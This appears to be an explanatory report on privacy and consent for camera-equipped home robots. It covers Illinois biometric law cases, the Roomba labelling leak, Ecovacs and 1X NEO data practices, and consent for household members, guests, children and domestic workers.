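| Point cloud of a head | If the processing allows identification | Probably, as a scan of face geometry that can identify someone |
| Recording of speech | Not by itself | Not on the list |
| Voiceprint | Yes | Yes |
| Gait template | Yes, if it allows identification | Not on the list |
| Point cloud of a person's back | If the processing allows identification | Not on the list |

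BIPA's exclusion of photographs does not extend to face templates made from them. In Patel, an earlier case against Facebook, the court treated the company's creation of such templates from uploaded pictures as exactly the harm that BIPA was meant to prevent. But BIPA's list of biometric identifiers apparently does not cover a delivery robot recognising people by their walk, or Aescape's massage table measuring a client's back, however detailed the measurement.

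### What BIPA requires, and what a breach costs

Before collecting a biometric identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, for what purpose and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. It must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, and it needs consent to disclose them except in a few cases, such as when there is a warrant.

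These duties apply to any "private entity", which the Act defines to include individuals. A robot's owner could therefore owe a guest written notice if the owner obtains the scan. State and local agencies and contractors working for them are exempt, so BIPA doesn't cover a police robot. Another exemption covers financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law. ISBA's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026), a bar association's case summary, reports that a federal appeals court exempted a contractor that supplied voice recognition to a financial planning company, presumably on this ground. A robot maker would find it hard to claim this exemption.

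BIPA has force because people can sue under it without waiting for a regulator to act. A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees.

In 2023, in a case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan gives rise to a new claim. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. A robot that computed a guest's face template once a second during an hour's visit would make 3,600 scans, which at $1,000 each would come to $3.6 million. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method. Under that limit, the guest could recover at most $1,000 for negligent collection. The Act's separate limit for disclosures covers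 those made to "the same recipient", so a company that passed the scan to several others might owe more.

The amendment didn't say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Chief Judge Brennan (2026) held in April that it does. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have received up to $7.5 million. Under the amendment, he can get at most $5,000 for all of those scans.

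The outcome depended on whether the amendment had changed people's rights or only their remedies, because Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to pending cases. Clay and the other plaintiffs argued that counting thousands of violations as one changed their rights, and at least one district court had agreed. Brennan replied that the legislature had rewritten only the section on damages, not the one on companies' duties. He added that courts seem to have discretion over whether to award these damages, so the plaintiffs had never been guaranteed any sum.

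The ruling is a federal court's prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree. For now, the ruling ends damages per scan in federal cases within the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A group of ten thousand passers-by could still win $10 million, at $1,000 each.

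### Data that could identify someone but doesn't

Most robots measure faces and bodies to avoid or follow people, without identifying anyone. Companies with similar technology have argued that BIPA shouldn't apply to them because they don't use their data to identify people, and courts have mostly rejected the argument. Apple made it in Hazlitt v. Apple, a case about its Photos app, but an Illinois federal court said a scan counts if the company *could* use it to identify someone. Troutman, a law firm, described a 2023 case against Lytx, which supplies cameras and video analysis to trucking companies. Lytx argued that the driver suing it had never alleged that it used his data to identify him. The judge let the case go ahead because she read BIPA as meant to ensure that people know what will happen to their data before they hand it over.

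The plaintiff in Zellmer v. Meta, Clayton Zellmer, had never used Facebook, but its software had made face signatures from photographs of him that his friends uploaded. The trial court ruled against him because, it said, Facebook couldn't possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeals court rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes the data of people who have no relationship with the company. On this reading, a guest or a passer-by has the same rights as the robot's buyer, even if that is inconvenient for the maker.

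Zellmer still lost, because the court held that an identifier must be able to identify a person and that Facebook's signatures of non-users couldn't. The court relied mainly on the product manager's declaration that the numbers in a signature were impossible to reverse and that Facebook deleted them within a fraction of a second. Zellmer pointed to the software's guesses about age and gender, but the court thought these could only narrow down who a person might be.

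The weak point in this reasoning is that Facebook used the same kind of numerical signature to identify its users by name. The difference was that it kept templates of its users' faces and none of Zellmer's. A home robot that compares a guest's face with the family's templates, finds no match and deletes the result is treating the guest much as Facebook treated Zellmer. If the robot keeps the guest's template so that it can greet them next time, it can single them out, with or without a name, and its maker would have a hard time relying on the Zellmer ruling.

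The court also left open whether making a signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it. Other courts may not follow the ruling. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, the law professor Goldman (2024) noted that the Ninth Circuit, which sits on the West Coast, isn't normally the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expected BIPA litigation to slow a lot if other courts did follow it.

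There is a good case for the "could" test, because a company that holds a detailed scan of someone's head can start using it for recognition next year, and that person is unlikely to find out. The drawback is that the test also covers companies that don't want to identify anyone. It will also cover more scans as recognition improves, because a scan that can't be used to identify anyone today may be usable for that later.

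### Scanning a head to fit or treat it

The closest case so far to a robot that scans heads involves a website that scanned customers' faces through their own cameras to show how glasses would look on them. The website belongs to Gunnar Optiks, which sells eyewear that it says relieves the strain of looking at screens. William Clements sued, and in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived his case after a lower court had dismissed it. Judge Frank Easterbrook's opinion is on FindLaw as *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*.

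Gunnar accepted that BIPA covers information about faces and didn't claim to have followed the rules on consent, so nobody tested whether a fitting tool, which doesn't need to know who the customer is, produces data that can identify them. Gunnar relied instead on BIPA's exemption for information captured from a patient in a health care setting or collected for treatment under HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy. Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that an Illinois court had already rejected the argument about patients in another case against Gunnar, because an online shop isn't a health care setting.

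Easterbrook also found the second argument unconvincing, at least at that stage. He focused on the purpose of the scan, which seemed "aesthetic, not medical", even if the glasses themselves do some good. He also read the reference to HIPAA as implying that a company must comply with that law to benefit from the exemption. But he said the final answer would depend on the evidence, and that a scan which improved the physical fit of prescription glasses might qualify.

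BIPA could therefore cover a scan by one robot but not the same scan by another. A robot that measures a head to cut hair or fit a hat would have little chance of qualifying for the health exemption. A clinic's robot that takes identical measurements to fit a prescribed device would have a much better chance, provided the clinic follows HIPAA. Home robots that offer exercises or massage for a sore neck would fall in between, and their makers can't count on qualifying by calling them wellness products. Quarles asks whether a company could voluntarily comply with HIPAA to escape BIPA, which the ruling doesn't settle.

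### Has Europe changed its definitions?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Mondaq, an earlier leaked draft would have limited the GDPR's specially protected categories to data that directly reveal something sensitive. Information about an illness that software inferred from the way someone walks might then have lost that protection. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal.

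The published Digital Omnibus proposal included a narrower definition of personal data, under which data wouldn't necessarily count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person. A contractor labelling unnamed point clouds of people's heads might have used this to argue that the GDPR didn't apply to its work. But the member states' negotiating position keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026.

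The EU's proposed data rules still include a new exception for biometric checks so far. The Commission's version would let companies use biometric data to confirm someone's identity if the data, or the means of using them, stay under that person's control. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, lists this as one of several new ways sensitive data could reach companies' systems. The member states say they have added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). When that article was published, the European Parliament hadn't agreed its own position, which it must do before negotiations can start.

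The exception would help a robot's owner more than a guest. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, separates verification, which uses a one-to-one comparison to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, from identification, which searches a database to find out who a person is. An owner who shows their face to unlock the robot is claiming an identity that the robot can verify. If the robot instead searches its templates to find out which guest has walked into the kitchen, it would still need another legal basis, such as the guest's explicit consent.

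## Which people get to see and hear the recordings?

Robot companies give three main groups of people access to recordings from homes. Labellers mark the objects in images so that software can learn to recognise them. Operators watch live video while they steer a robot through a task. Support and quality staff look at recordings when something goes wrong, such as a vacuum repeatedly getting stuck under a sofa. Because the company grants this access, security against outside intruders doesn't prevent it. A person who watches a robot's video can recognise a guest without any biometric template, by knowing the guest or by reading the name on a pharmacy bag.

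Some robot vacuums also let owners watch live video of the home on their phones, according to *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, an article by the Australian consumer group CHOICE. Dreame told the group that its robots keep nothing from these sessions unless the owner saves the video, which then goes to a cloud server.

### The Roomba pictures

In 2020 iRobot, the American company that makes the Roomba vacuum, collected training pictures with development versions of its J7 series. Employees and paid volunteers ran these robots in their homes in North America, Europe and Asia. The robots sent the pictures to iRobot's servers, and iRobot passed them to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires contractors around the world to label data. Some contractors in Venezuela posted pictures from the project in online groups where they discussed their work.

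MIT Technology Review revealed this in December 2022, after obtaining 15 of the screenshots. One showed a woman sitting on a toilet and another showed a child, according to the magazine's 2023 follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook*. iRobot had sent Scale AI some 2 million images, according to a passage from the original investigation quoted in beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. It's unclear how many others the workers shared, because these 15 became public only when somebody showed them to a journalist.

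Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy but wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela. They received the most intimate picture of the set, with the woman's face visible, even though they had nothing to label in it. A note on the picture told labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context.

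iRobot confirmed that the pictures were its own and ended its contract with Scale AI. Colin Angle, then its chief executive, defended the collection in iRobot's *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. He stressed that none of the pictures came from customers' robots. The development models had extra hardware and software, as well as a neon green sticker warning that they were recording video, and the people who used them had acknowledged how iRobot would collect the data. He blamed the leak on the labelling company. iRobot also told Marketplace that its retail J-series robots immediately delete any image in which they detect a person.

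It is harder to tell whether the testers had agreed to what happened. Nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's tests between 2019 and 2022 contacted MIT Technology Review, and half a dozen of them supplied similar versions of one agreement, about 1,300 words long. Testers who signed it agreed that iRobot could use video, images and audio for machine learning, and that outside companies might process their personal information under strict confidentiality. The agreement didn't mention that people would look at the images. Igor, a tester who works in IT for a bank, understood that somebody would tag the videos. He thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly, but he objected that a contractor had been able to export the data. Other testers had assumed that people would look only when the software had trouble.

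iRobot's spokesman replied that tests involving labelling came with additional terms, and that the people interviewed might not have taken part in the project that leaked. The company wouldn't share its agreements with the magazine, so the woman in the picture may have signed something clearer. The testers who came forward were also unhappy ones, and may not be typical. But iRobot's own account of the terms has a weakness that doesn't depend on them. The company encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot was working. A family that runs a vacuum several times a week for weeks is unlikely to manage that every time.

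### What Ecovacs owners opted into

Angle's main defence was that iRobot hadn't used recordings from its customers' homes. But in October 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Ecovacs, the Chinese maker of Deebot vacuums, was training its AI on photos, videos and voice recordings from customers who had joined a "product improvement program" in its app. On the sign-up page, Ecovacs told customers that joining would help improve the product, but not what the robot would collect. It directed them to the details without giving a link.

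The details were in the privacy policy, elsewhere in the app. In *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted ABC's account of what the policy allowed. Ecovacs could collect maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and videos for research, and it could keep and use recordings that the owner had deleted in the app. Owners who deleted a recording might therefore have removed only their own access to it.

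Ecovacs responded that its customers were taking part willingly and that the robot anonymised their data before uploading it. CHOICE found that the company's policy was more specific, promising to blur any area of an image where the software detects the shape of a human body. Even if blurring hides who is in a picture, it does not anonymise a voice recording or a map of somebody's house. Customers would need to know what the robot does to those before they could judge the company's claim.

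The policy also describes a narrower kind of review, in which a vacuum that can't identify an object takes a photo and asks the owner for permission to share it. If the company's AI can't identify the object either, employees of Ecovacs's affiliates in China look at the photo. This is better than a general programme because the owner decides about a particular picture and knows why the company wants it.

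Ecovacs also recruits volunteers to test new products. According to its *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement*, people under 18 can't take part, and the company will delete any data about minors that it "occasionally" collects. A camera-equipped vacuum tested in a home with children will probably collect such data every day.

### Why NEO needs an operator

1X has an employee take over its humanoid robot, NEO, because a person can usually work out what to do in a kitchen they have never seen. NEO's software learns from examples, and every kitchen has some combination of clutter, lighting and awkward cupboards that the examples didn't include. A humanoid that misjudges its grip on a wine glass breaks it, whereas a robot vacuum that fails to recognise a sock can still clean most of the floor. NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) argued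 in *Home robots can already walk* that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

That employee sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains. 1X can't blur the whole picture to protect the household's privacy, because the operator has to see a glass clearly enough to pick it up. 1X also records these sessions to train NEO, so an owner who wants help with the dishes is also being asked to supply training material. Ynetnews' *NEO* quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, telling Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal that the company can't improve the product without its customers' data.

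It is hard to establish how many homes this affects. 1X took 10,000 orders in October 2025, but deliveries to paying customers had barely begun by late 2026, if they had begun at all. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article from late October, says in its headline that humanoids have finally arrived in flats, but it describes NEO as on sale, which doesn't mean customers have received it. Contrary Research describes deliveries as under way but gives no number.

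### What the promised controls leave open

1X has promised owners four controls. Ynetnews and The Jerusalem Post describe three of them: the owner's approval, blurring and no-go zones. The fourth, an opt-out from training, is in 1X's FAQ, which TechRadar quotes.

| Control | What 1X promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's approval | An operator takes over only at times the owner allows | A guest who arrives during one of those times may not know that anyone is watching |
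| Blurring | Software blurs people in the operator's view | Voices and names on envelopes can still identify them, and the stored copy may not be blurred |
| No-go zones | A remotely operated robot stays out of rooms the owner has marked | The cameras can see through an open door, and the microphones can pick up sound through a closed one |
| Opt-out from training | 1X doesn't use the owner's data to improve NEO | The operator still sees the live video, and a model keeps what it has already learned |

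The Jerusalem Post reports that the owner can have figures blurred, whereas Ynetnews reports that 1X will blur the faces of people who don't wish to appear. To blur only those people, the robot has to recognise them, so it would probably need a biometric template of each person who objected. Blurring everybody avoids this, although the operator must still be able to see where people are standing to avoid hitting them.

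1X also states in its answers that it doesn't sell the training data or use it to build a profile of the owner. These promises are useful, but it is unclear how firmly they bind the company. Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025), anyone who orders a NEO declares that they have read and consent to the company's privacy policy. That policy doesn't cover what the robot records and contains none of the four controls. According to its section on children, the website isn't directed at them and 1X doesn't knowingly collect their personal information. This claim is plausible for an online shop, but an operator working in a family's kitchen will soon know that children are present.

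1X could still issue separate terms for the robot before it delivers one. Early buyers would then have ordered without seeing the terms that matter most to their families and guests. They could presumably cancel without losing much, though, since Mielnik gives the deposit as only $200.

### Do developers need recordings from real homes?

Angle wrote that better home robots will always need real-world data, and Børnich's remark about customers' data is a stronger version of the same claim. There is a good argument for both, because homes contain things that no engineer would think of and a robot has to cope with them.

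Suppose one home in 1,000 has a feature that makes a robot fail, such as an unusual stair rail. A developer who collects data in 50 homes has about a 5% chance of finding one with that feature, and would need roughly 3,000 homes to raise the chance to 95%. Staged homes, where a company furnishes rooms and hires people to live or act in them, can't easily reach that number. They are still useful for problems the developer already knows about, because someone can install the stair rail and everyone in the room can know about the cameras.

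Simulation costs much less per room. A developer can generate millions of kitchens with no real people in them, and nobody has to label the pictures by hand because the software already has the position of every object. Simulators generally handle walking and rigid objects better than cloth, liquids and other soft things, which are involved in a lot of housework. A robot that has learned to fold simulated towels will probably need practice with real ones, but it can get much of that practice in a laboratory.

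Companies can collect data from real homes by paying volunteers. When Angle replied to the magazine's investigation, iRobot was training its software only on data from paid collectors, employees and its own laboratories, and he wrote that its robots could recognise more than 80 common household objects. So a company could build a good obstacle-avoiding vacuum without its customers' pictures. However, the leaked pictures came from paid volunteers too. Paying volunteers lets a company explain the risks properly, but labellers still see the same pictures. The pay can also be poor. One Roomba tester received a $30 gift card for three months of daily recording.

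For humanoids, the main argument for using customers' homes seems to be cost. The most that testers told MIT Technology Review they had received was $120 each. At that rate, 10,000 volunteers would cost $1.2 million, and lending each of them a NEO would tie up robots worth $200 million at the retail price. Companies avoid that expense when customers buy the robots. Saving money is an understandable reason to want customers' data, but it is a weaker reason than needing the data, and it doesn't justify making collection hard to refuse. A company that needs recordings of rare failures could also ask for only the two minutes in which the robot dropped something, rather than the whole evening.

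### The labellers and operators as workers

The Venezuelan labellers harmed the household by breaking confidentiality, but they were also working under difficult conditions. Remotasks, the Scale AI subsidiary that handles such work, ran a special programme for Venezuelans from March 2020 to April 2021, while the country was in a deep crisis. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, describes the programme's training and minimum hourly wage as improved conditions, which suggests that workers on the platform couldn't ordinarily count on either. It is unclear whether the people who posted the Roomba pictures belonged to this programme, but the dates overlap.

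If Guo is right that the workers posted the pictures to get help, a confidential place to ask questions might have prevented the leak more effectively than a stricter contract. It would also have helped the workers. They don't need to see a stranger on the toilet to label a bath mat, and a labeller who opens such a picture, like the woman in it, had no choice in the matter.

1X's operators are employees, which should give them more protection than contractors on a labelling platform and give the company more control over who watches. This will become expensive as 1X grows. If 10,000 NEOs each needed an operator for one hour a day, 1X would have to staff 1,250 eight-hour shifts every day. Mielnik reports a subscription price of $499 a month. At an assumed labour cost of $20 an hour, an operator for one hour a day would cost $600 over a 30-day month, which is more than the subscription price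 even without the cost of the robot. 1X would have a strong incentive either to make the robot autonomous quickly or to hire cheaper operators elsewhere, as iRobot did indirectly for labelling.

The robot also records every movement of its operators' hands, so a manager could measure how fast they load a dishwasher. These recordings train the software that is supposed to replace the operators. Operators may also witness things they did not expect to deal with, such as a fall, a violent argument or a neglected child. They need to know whether to call for help when this happens, and whether doing so would breach the household's privacy.

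### When the maker is sold or goes bankrupt

People who agree to let a robot record them are trusting a particular company, and that company can change owners. In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion. The deal worried privacy advocates because Amazon already had smart speakers and doorbell cameras in many of the same homes. Amazon abandoned the deal in January 2024, when European regulators were preparing to object on competition grounds. iRobot's finances got worse, and in December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy protection with a plan to give all its shares to Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots and had bought its debt.

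After a takeover of its shares, iRobot remains the controller of any recordings and maps it has kept, and is still bound by its existing promises. But the new owner can appoint the managers, decide which staff and suppliers need access, and rewrite the privacy policy for the future. Customers who chose an American brand in 2021 and testers whose living rooms appear in the training data had no say in any of this.

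The law is different if a bankrupt company sells its customer data. If the company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, American bankruptcy law allows a sale that breaks the policy only after a court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and approved the terms. 1X's policy expressly allows it to sell or transfer information in a bankruptcy, so a sale of its website data wouldn't break the policy, and customers wouldn't get this protection.

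Bystanders have even less protection. The bankruptcy rule covers details such as names and addresses that people gave the company to get something for their household, and other information linked to those details. A guest who appeared in a robot's video didn't buy anything from the company or give it any details, so the rule probably doesn't cover the recording of that guest.

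## Who can consent to a robot in the home?

1X promises that its operators will take over a NEO only at times the owner allows, and an Ecovacs vacuum asks its owner before sharing a photograph of an object it can't identify. Both companies treat the owner's consent as enough, although their robots also record everyone else in the house, including people who never had a chance to answer and people who couldn't safely have said no.

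### What counts as consent

European data protection law sets strict conditions for consent, and consent that fails any of them is invalid. *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), explains the conditions. Consent is informed if people know beforehand who will use their data, what kind of data it is and what it is for. It is specific if they can agree to one purpose and refuse another. It is free if they can refuse without suffering for it, and revocable if they can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. They must also actively show that they agree, so silence doesn't count as consent.

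A recording can be lawful even if the person's consent was invalid, because the company may have another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. But the company can't use the invalid consent to justify the recording.

The buyer comes closest to giving valid consent, because they chose the robot and can switch it off or sell it. But their consent often isn't specific. The EDPB gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose that is too vague, and Ecovacs's "product improvement program" sounds similarly vague. Buyers aren't always well informed either. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* that an average adult would need between 53 and 71 minutes to read a typical privacy policy from the 49 apps they studied.

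### A partner who didn't want the robot

A partner who argued against the robot may know as much about it as the buyer does. But the partner's consent isn't freely given, because they can avoid the robot only by staying out of the rooms where it works or moving out. Their consent is also hard to withdraw if the account belongs to the buyer. Only a few of the apps that He and colleagues tested had permission settings for other people in the household, and the main user controlled those settings.

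Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, studied how people who live together would manage a shared robot. They invited 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, to a laboratory that resembled a living room. All but one of the households included an adult with a four-year degree. Each household met a Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, which a researcher openly controlled. The members marked on a plan of their home where the robot could go, then discussed awkward situations, such as a robot in the hallway overhearing somebody plan a surprise party, and designed features to deal with them. Nobody took the robot home, so the study shows what people think they would want rather than how they would live with it.

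Members of the same household sometimes couldn't agree on which rooms the robot could enter. One woman asked how people would know if another resident had left the robot recording to check later what they had done all day. Most participants liked separate profiles, which would stop one member from opening another's conversations with the robot. But like selective blurring, profiles require the robot to recognise each person, so a reluctant partner might have to give it biometric data to get some privacy from the partner who bought it.

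Almost all the households also wanted physical controls, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. These suit the partner better than profiles do because anyone in the room can use them without an account, but they only work until the buyer switches the robot back on.

### Children, and the parents who answer for them

Young children can't give informed consent because they don't understand what happens to a robot's recordings. The usual legal solution is to ask a parent. In the EU, a parent must give or authorise consent for online services offered directly to a child under 16, although countries may lower that age to 13.

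Parental consent assumes that the parent and the child want the same thing. It may protect a child from a company, but it can't protect the child from monitoring by that parent. In one of Li and colleagues' sessions, a mother suggested sending the robot to her children's rooms to check on them. Her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off, and the mother could imagine the two of them "going back and forth". Six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls, and parents of older children wanted to review what their children had said to the robot.

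In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) generally requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025 to cover biometric identifiers, and most companies must comply by 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* quotes the new definition, which includes voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. COPPA is broader in this respect than the Illinois biometric law, which doesn't list gait.

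The FTC dropped an even broader phrase that would have covered all data derived from a child's voice, walk or face. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, reports that templates made from such data still count if software can use them to recognise someone. The company doesn't need to have used them that way, so the argument that Apple and Lytx tried in Illinois would probably fail under COPPA too. Companies must also get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information, according to Alston & Bird.

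COPPA applies to services aimed at children, and to other services only if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. It clearly covers a toy robot that chats with seven-year-olds, but its application to a general household robot is less clear, because the maker can say that it sells to adults. That defence would look weak once a 1X operator had seen a toddler in the kitchen, though a court would still have to decide whether the robot's video counts as information collected online from the child. When other children visit, the company needs consent from their parents, not from the parent who set up the robot.

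### Guests

A guest may not learn about the robot until it comes into the room, and ringing the doorbell doesn't show agreement to being recorded. A host could hand over the privacy policy at the door, but reading it would take about an hour at the speed He and colleagues assumed.

About half the households in Li and colleagues' study wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot, partly to protect the family's data. Some participants also felt uneasy about recording visitors without permission, and suggested unplugging the robot or asking first. One couple in their sixties said they would explain what the robot could and couldn't do, and bring it out only if their guests wanted to see it. This comes close to valid consent, because the robot stays away until the guest says yes.

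Li and colleagues recommend a "guest mode" that stops visitors from seeing the household's data or giving the robot tasks without permission. This protects the family, but it would do less for the guest than the couple's approach. To protect guests as well, the mode would also have to stop the robot from keeping recordings of them.

The makers of similar devices mostly leave consent to the owner. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, graded the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbell and security camera on six criteria. All 20 earned full marks on the four that mainly concern the owner, such as control over stored data. The other two concerned bystanders. Eleven brands acknowledged that their devices collect bystanders' data, five did so partly and four didn't. None had an adequate way to tell bystanders about the recording and let them object, though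 eight got partial credit.

Liu and colleagues also quote ten brands whose policies pass responsibility for other people to the customer. Google Nest, for instance, tells customers that "You (not Nest) are responsible" for complying with the law, which may mean putting up a notice or getting visitors' explicit consent. This makes some sense because the host, unlike the company, can talk to the guest. But hosts can pass on only what the company has told them, and few people want to ask a visiting friend to fill in a consent form.

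Policies for doorbells may differ from policies for robots, and a company may do more or less than its policy describes. He and colleagues got closer to actual practice by trying their 49 Chinese apps on iPhones and checking whether the settings matched the policies. Thirty-six of the apps could operate cameras. None gave people without an account a notice, a way to consent or a way to delete their data. Nineteen of the policies covered sharing data with other members of the household, but most didn't explain how those people would agree to it. One covered home robots and let the owner share control of the robot with other account holders, but this doesn't help visitors. These results matter outside China because Chinese companies make most of the world's robot vacuums, although their apps may be different abroad.

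### Cleaners and carers

A cleaner may know exactly what a robot records and still be unable to refuse because they could lose the job. The EDPB uses the employer-employee relationship as its example of a power imbalance that stops consent from being free.

*Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) examines an extreme form of this imbalance in Jordan. Most domestic workers there are migrants, and under the kafala (sponsorship) system they can't resign or change employers without their employer's written approval. The researchers reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 and conducted 28 more in 2025, 16 of them with earlier participants. They spoke to workers, households that employed them, regulators, labour law experts and activists. Jordan introduced a data protection law in 2023, between the two rounds of interviews.

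One worker said of the camera in the house where she worked, "Nobody asked me." Another told the researchers he couldn't say anything. In 2022 some workers had tried to question the monitoring, but by 2025 they were more likely to change how they worked, for example by worrying about how long they paused. Albayaydh and colleagues warn against mistaking this for acceptance.

In 2022, employers mostly justified cameras on safety grounds. By 2025, several pointed out that the new law didn't forbid cameras at home and took this as permission. Albayaydh and colleagues call this the "compliance paradox", where a law intended to protect privacy can give people a new way to justify surveillance.

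The interviews support the claim about how employers talk, but they can't show that the law led to more surveillance. Smart devices were also spreading during those three years, and 12 of the 28 people interviewed in 2025 were new to the study. The devices were mainly cameras and speakers rather than robots. Kafala gives employers far more power than they have in many other countries. A self-employed cleaner with twenty clients can afford to turn one down, but a live-in carer whose visa depends on the job is in much the same position as the workers in Jordan.

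### When someone can no longer withdraw

Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia agrees to have a care robot, knowing that her daughter can look through its camera. Two years later she has forgotten the agreement and takes the robot for a stranger. Her consent was informed, specific and free when she gave it, but she can't withdraw it because she no longer understands what she agreed to, and the robot keeps recording. The EDPB's rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it doesn't help her much, because even if the off button is still easy to press, she doesn't know what it is for.

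Her earlier decision still deserves weight, especially if she made it to stay in her own home for longer. But it doesn't settle every later question, such as whether a software update may start analysing her speech for signs of decline. Her consent could have had an end date, so that somebody had to review the arrangement instead of letting it continue by default.

Before their research sessions with children, Li and colleagues asked the adults for written consent and the children for verbal "assent", a simpler sign of willingness. The woman's family could look for similar signs in her behaviour. If she keeps covering the camera, or becomes upset whenever the robot enters her bedroom, they could treat that as a refusal, at least for that room. Ideally, the daughter wouldn't make this judgement alone, because she is also the person who watches the video.

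### Showing people that a sensor is off

People can't object to a recording they don't notice. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on what worries people about home robots and how a robot could show that it isn't recording.

In the first study, 90 people read descriptions of 12 imaginary assistants and rated how concerned each would make them about their privacy. Each assistant had one of four levels of movement (staying in one place, following a set path, roaming one floor or reaching every floor) and one of three levels of interaction (only observing, turning to look around, or also handling objects). Concern rose with each increase in movement or interaction.

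Windl and colleagues found that movement affected participants' ratings more than interaction did. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.226 for movement and 0.059 for interaction. Participants explained that they could put a stationary device where nothing private happened, but one that could reach every floor left them "no safe place in the house".

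In the second study, 22 people in three focus groups invented ways for a robot to show the state of its camera, microphones or internet connection. The researchers sorted the ideas into 86 patterns. In 33 of them, which the researchers called interventions, the robot physically prevents a sensor or connection from working, for example by covering the camera lens. In the other 53, the robot only signals that a sensor or connection is off, with a light, a gesture or a spoken message. Several participants noted that people must trust the manufacturer in order to believe a signal.

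In the third study, 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of one pattern and rated it from 0 to 100 on eight scales, including privacy, trust and how disturbing it was. Eight of the ten best patterns overall were interventions. A robot that covered its camera got the highest rating for privacy, followed by one that detached its microphone and one that unplugged the microphone's cable. The lowest ratings went to robots that tried to block sound by covering their ears, facing a wall or parking against a pillow, probably because people doubted that these would work. A robot that destroyed itself rated well on privacy and trust, but participants found it by far the most disturbing.

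The exact ranking is less reliable than you would expect from a sample of 1,720, because only 20 people rated each pattern. If their ratings typically varied by 30 points, the average for a pattern would have a standard error of almost 7 points, so two patterns 10 points apart might not differ. Windl and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 86 patterns performed about equally well.

Windl and colleagues also asked people to imagine owning the robot. A first-time guest might not recognise a gesture that the owner learned months ago, or might not believe it. Covering the camera was the best-rated pattern for privacy, but it is practical only when nobody needs the robot to do a chore. Showing a cleaner that the camera is on keeps them informed without making them any freer to refuse to be filmed.

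### The household exemption

Under European law, a guest who never consented to being recorded may have no claim against the host. The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do as part of a "purely personal or household activity". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?* explains that the exemption holds as long as the person doesn't use the data for professional or commercial activity or make it public. A host who keeps a robot's video of a dinner party is probably exempt, but loses the exemption by posting it publicly. Whether the exemption applies is less clear when an owner uses the robot's video to check a cleaner's work, because the recording then has some connection with a professional activity.

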